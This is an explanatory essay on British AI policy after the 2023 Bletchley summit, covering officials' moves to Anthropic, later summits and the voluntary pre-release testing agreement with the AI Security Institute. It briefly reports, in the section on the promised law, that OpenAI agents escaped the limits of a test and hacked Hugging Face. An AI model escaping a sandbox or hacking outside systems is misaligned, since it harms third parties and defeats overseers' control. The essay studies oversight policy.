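ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Microsoft post sets essentially the same conditions. Sunak said he would give his pay from both companies to the Richmond Project, a charity he set up with his wife.

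ACOBA found no suggestion that he had taken any decision in office in expectation of the Anthropic job, and did not think anyone could reasonably see the job as a reward. But it accepted that some of his policies could have benefited the company, and that people might reasonably worry about unfair access. Its letter on Anthropic says he met the company once, at a roundtable in May 2023, but its letter on Microsoft also lists a meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind on 24 April, on Britain's role in frontier AI. The April date could be a mistake for 24 May, when the roundtable took place. If the April date is right, he was discussing the subject with the three labs a month earlier than the public record of the summit's origins suggests.

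Sunak was one of several people from Bletchley who later took roles at Anthropic. Liam Booth-Smith, his former Downing Street chief of staff, took a job in its external affairs team in May 2025 (ACOBA, *Liam Booth-Smith*, 2025). Tino Cuéllar, who had chaired one of the first-day roundtables for the Carnegie Endowment, became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer in August 2026 (Dastin, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*, 2026). Clifford joined the company a month later.

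The government's handling of Clifford's move to Anthropic did not inspire much confidence. A letter from the science minister, McDonald (2026), says officials learned of the move on 31 July and agreed safeguards that would let him go on chairing ARIA. The arrangement lasted four days after Anthropic's announcement. Stan (2026) notes in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that the Guardian said MPs had forced Clifford out, while Clifford presented his resignation as his own choice. He stayed as interim chair until 6 November, and ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), the chair of the Business and Trade Committee asked whether the department had considered how the arrangement would look to the public.

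openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI* (2026) sees such moves as a "soft" corruption of public life. Few people had run international AI diplomacy, though, and any lab that wanted to deal with governments would have tried to hire from that small group. Even so, a revolving door can affect decisions without anyone making a deal, if officials and ministers know who might employ them next. Gill mentioned in the week after the summit that people were already suggesting a Silicon Valley job for Sunak. ACOBA's letters deal with particular decisions and particular information, and a general habit of seeing AI policy from the labs' side would not show up in either.

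### What wider summits gained and lost

France tried a wider agenda at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Two of the main themes were the future of work and AI in the public interest, much as the open letter's signatories would have wished. The summit had far more participants than Bletchley, and 58 countries signed its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but Britain and the United States, where most frontier labs are based, did not. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and included too little on national security. The wider agenda was probably only part of the reason for the refusals, since the new American administration was hostile to AI regulation in general.

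The Paris summit in February 2025 had more guests, but technology executives were as prominent there as they had been at Bletchley Park. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to promote 109 billion euros of investment in French AI.

India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was broader again and the first in the series to be hosted by a developing country. Its seven working groups covered subjects such as skills, inclusion and access to computing power, which were priorities for countries that had been on the margins of the discussion in 2023. One group covered safety, so the frontier risks that had filled most of Bletchley's agenda were now one topic among several.

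## The testing agreement with the companies and what became of it (November 2023 to December 2026)

### The case for testing before legislating

Sunak made his case for government testing a week before the summit. The only people testing the safety of AI, Sunak said, were the organisations developing it. They did not always understand what their models might become able to do, and competition gave them a reason to hurry, so Britain should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. A new AI Safety Institute would do the work. (The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and AISI stands for both names.)

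In the same speech he ruled out early legislation. He wanted, on principle, a presumption in favour of innovation, and he argued that nobody could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand".

Clifford gave MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee a fuller argument for outside testing. OpenAI finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and then spent six months testing it, mostly in-house. He thought this responsible, but said that a private company does not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them. He also said that OpenAI had been able to wait because it had no serious rival at the time, and that for its next model "the commercial pressure to release it early will be very large".

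His point about national security is hard to dispute, but his point about commercial pressure counts as much against a voluntary agreement as against self-testing. A month's delay costs a company the same sales whoever runs the tests, and a company in a hurry can break a promise more easily than a legal duty.

Sunak's argument that AI was not yet understood well enough to regulate was also a good reason not to write detailed safety limits into law in 2023. But it was a poor reason to leave testing voluntary, because Parliament could require developers to hand over their models for testing without first knowing what the models could do. Georg Riekeles of the European Policy Centre and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, objected that the government's approach left the dominant firms in control. They were right about access to models, since each company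 could still decide whether and when to submit one.

Ministers expected to legislate eventually. At the end of the summit, Sunak said that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary, Bracknell News reported. A week later Donelan told the Commons that the government would "absolutely" bring forward a law, but would not rush to do so (Inverness Courier, *Government not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary*). In a later policy paper, the government predicted that every country would need one, but only once understanding of the risks "has matured" (Pinsent Masons, *AI laws inevitable but not right for today, says UK government*). On this account, the testing would help provide the understanding needed for a law.

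### Four versions of one agreement

The session on 2 November brought together the leaders of ten countries (the G7 members plus Australia, South Korea and Singapore), the EU and ten companies. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Clifford counted nine, presumably treating Google and Google DeepMind as one. He said China was absent because Chinese and Western AI companies serve separate markets.

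UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the companies' agreement was voluntary or binding. It was voluntary, but what the companies agreed to do is harder to establish, because the government described it differently in the session statement, Sunak's closing speech, the Chair's summary of the summit and UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a ministerial statement made a week later.

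| Text | What the companies did, in the government's words | Promise of access before release? |
|---|---|---|
| UK government, session statement | "recognised the importance" of working with governments on testing | No. Tests "should be conducted before and after" deployment |
| Sunak, closing speech | reached a "landmark agreement" and agreed to "deepen the privileged access" Britain had | Yes, in general terms |
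| UK government, Chair's summary | agreed to "state-led testing" before release, and to "support" independent testing of their next models | Yes, but the companies' own words do not appear |
| UK Parliament, statement of 9 November | made a "joint agreement" on testing before and after release | Yes, with the same detailed wording as the Chair's summary |

The session statement is the most cautious of the four. It is also the only one that deals solely with this agreement, so it ought to be the best guide to the agreement's terms. In it, developers accept a responsibility to test their own models, and governments "recognise their increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations take place. It does not commit anyone to hand over a model. The British chair issued the statement, and no company signed it.

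The statement also gives each government the job of arranging tests for models "developed within their countries". Most of the companies present were American, so on a literal reading the US government had the main role. Britain could rely only on a clause protecting a country's right to look after its own citizens when companies deploy a model there.

The Chair's summary comes closest to a real commitment. The companies agreed that they "would support the next iteration of their models" undergoing "appropriate independent evaluation and testing". This promise covers only one generation of models, the independent tester need not be a government, and "appropriate" is very open to argument. Elsewhere in the summary, Britain welcomed commitments from the companies to let AISI test their models before deployment. These are much more specific, but the summary gives only the government's account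 of them.

Ministers and officials usually gave the public the stronger version of the agreement. The UK government announced that responsibility for judging the safety of frontier models would no longer rest "solely with the companies". Clifford told MPs that the developers had agreed to work with governments, including national security bodies, on testing the next generation of models before release. None of the four texts explains what should happen if a test reveals a danger, and the decision to release a model stayed with the company.

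Clifford mentioned separate agreements on model access between AISI and the companies, which kept the testers' inputs out of any future version of a model. As a principle, he said, governments should be able to test a model the way the public would use it, for example through a chatbot. If a company planned to release the whole model openly, or to let customers fine-tune it (train it further on specialised data), the testing had to cover that too. These are sensible working rules, and they suggest that cooperation had gone further than the session statement implies. But Clifford said he could not go into great detail, so outsiders had little to hold a company to.

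Some guests wanted more, and the Chair's summary lists their proposals to put the voluntary commitments on a legal footing "in due course", to make developers prove some models safe before deployment, and to let governments test models during training. The summit left all three to later meetings.

### What access AISI got

In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading labs had not given AISI access to models before release. Others disputed both the report and whether the companies had ever made a firm promise. The government's own texts offered support to both sides of the second dispute, since the Chair's summary read as though the labs had made such a promise, while the session statement recorded none.

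The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took the stricter view of the agreement. Computer Weekly reported its concern that AISI had been unable to test some models, despite the companies' voluntary agreement to allow it. Greg Clark said the summit had produced an agreement that developers "would submit new models" to AISI, and he wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that did not (WiredGov).

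Naming companies was about the easiest way to enforce a voluntary promise, but ministers were not inclined to do it. Donelan declined in 2024 to say which models AISI was testing, calling this "highly commercially sensitive information", according to the Jersey Evening Post. Secrecy is reasonable before a model is released, but whether AISI tested it beforehand is much less commercially sensitive once it is on sale, and the public has no other way to see whether companies are cooperating.

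AISI's access did improve. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart published the results of tests they had run on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1 before the models were released. The agreement had started to work, more than a year after Sunak announced it. But both reports came out after the models did, so readers could not easily tell whether the tests had affected the releases.

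The complaints continued in August 2025, when 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a safety pledge in the way it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. They relied on commitments that companies had made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. These were more explicit than anything from Bletchley Park but also voluntary, so the lawmakers could do no more than embarrass Google.

By 2026 the cooperation was substantial. AISI had early access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that three labs were giving access. If his count was complete, the practice still covered fewer developers than the nine in the 2023 agreement. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that two OpenAI tools broke AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours. This result supports Sunak's view that the government needed its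 own testers.

At a hearing of the Business and Trade Committee in July 2026, its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, raised a new difficulty, saying the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models in recent weeks. Narayan did not dispute this, and replied that Britain should build "leverage" by securing essential supplies such as chips, finding several suppliers for them and becoming strong in selected technologies. He also said the government was not spending heavily on a frontier language model of its own. That may be the right economic choice, but it leaves AISI dependent on models that foreign companies own and foreign governments can withhold.

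### The promised law

Labour had promised to replace the voluntary arrangement. After the summit Peter Kyle, then shadow technology secretary, attacked Sunak for warning of risks that "could end our way of life" and then refusing to hurry (LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements*). The party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" on the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that year made a similar commitment.

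Keir Starmer's government let these plans lapse. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), confirms that the government had introduced no such law by October 2026. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given ministers a power to make AI safety regulations, aimed mainly at illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it.

When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). This makes sense for a recruitment tool or a medical device, but works less well for a model that could help someone plan a biological attack, because testing before release is meant to find such an ability before anybody uses it.

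Pressure for a law grew during 2026. In a Lords debate in June, a speaker cited the Ada Lovelace Institute, one of the civil society guests at Bletchley Park, which had called the government's approach chronically insufficient and "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In July OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chi Onwurah, who now chaired the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the hack (the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

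Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary" but not to rely on "law alone". He compared AISI to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Parliament created because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison is good but does not quite help him, because the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter mills, while AISI, which has over a hundred technical experts, has to ask the companies for access.

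That same month the government moved some way towards giving the state such a right by tabling a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Byrne's committee, by now the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, set out to assess the proposals. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a hearing on 13 October at which MPs questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with AISI.

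On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which praises AISI's work but warns that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". Nor does it guarantee that a company will act when AISI's assessment of a model differs from its own. The MPs listed ten gaps in the British system, including no statutory power to obtain models, no requirement for safety evidence before release and no power to stop deployment. These are much the same gaps that the Bletchley texts had left three years earlier.

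### Would a law cost Britain its access?

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, responded for the government on 6 December that testing before release should not become a legal duty, because a country that required it alone might find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law. Officials also feared that a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access to American tools, according to Constantin, who cites a Guardian report.

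The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had just called for testing before release to become the norm. Andy Burnham, by now prime minister, had included independent verification among four principles for AI, though without committing to new laws (Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*). Reynolds's dispute with Byrne was about compulsion, not the value of the tests. Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

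The officials' fear is more plausible than Reynolds's. A lab that withdrew its products from Britain would lose paying customers, whereas one that stopped giving AISI early access would lose very little under the present arrangement. A legal duty could change this by making access for AISI a condition of selling in Britain. It is uncertain whether the British market is big enough for that to work. The EU can take more risks with its AI Act because labs would lose far more by leaving its market.

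A British law would have less effect on the American government. If Washington delays a model, Parliament cannot overrule it, and a dispute over regulation might make the delays longer. *Guardrails for growth* partly concedes this, since the MPs acknowledge that most of the best models come from firms outside Britain's jurisdiction and want a global convention on AI safety as well as domestic law.

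Reynolds's position also fits poorly with the clause his government had tabled in October. If the labs are as easily put off as he suggested, a power to inspect them anywhere in the world should worry them too, even though a discretionary power is milder than a duty that applies to every release and ministers could hold it in reserve while the labs cooperated.

### Deference, weakness or partnership

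The charge that the government deferred to the companies is strongest for the early period. In 2023 Britain had just gathered the main developers and most of its allies, and several participants thought the commitments would have to become law. Sunak chose not to seek even a legal duty for companies to hand over their models, and his government then kept secret which companies were cooperating. These terms were about as easy as the labs could have wanted, though nothing in the public record shows that they demanded them.

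Weak bargaining power explains the events of 2026 better than deference does. It accounts for Reynolds's warning, Narayan's talk of leverage and the delays from Washington. A government that simply wanted to please the labs would not have tabled a clause letting it inspect and test them. AISI has learned things from the partnership that no British official could have learned otherwise, but the partnership continues only while the companies, and increasingly the American government, want it to.

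The government's reason for avoiding a law has also changed. In 2023 ministers did not yet understand the technology well enough to legislate, an obstacle that more testing would eventually have removed. In 2026 they feared that legislating would lose them access, and on that reasoning Britain has more to lose from a law as AISI's access improves. Acting with other countries would reduce that risk, and Burnham has made AI a central subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.
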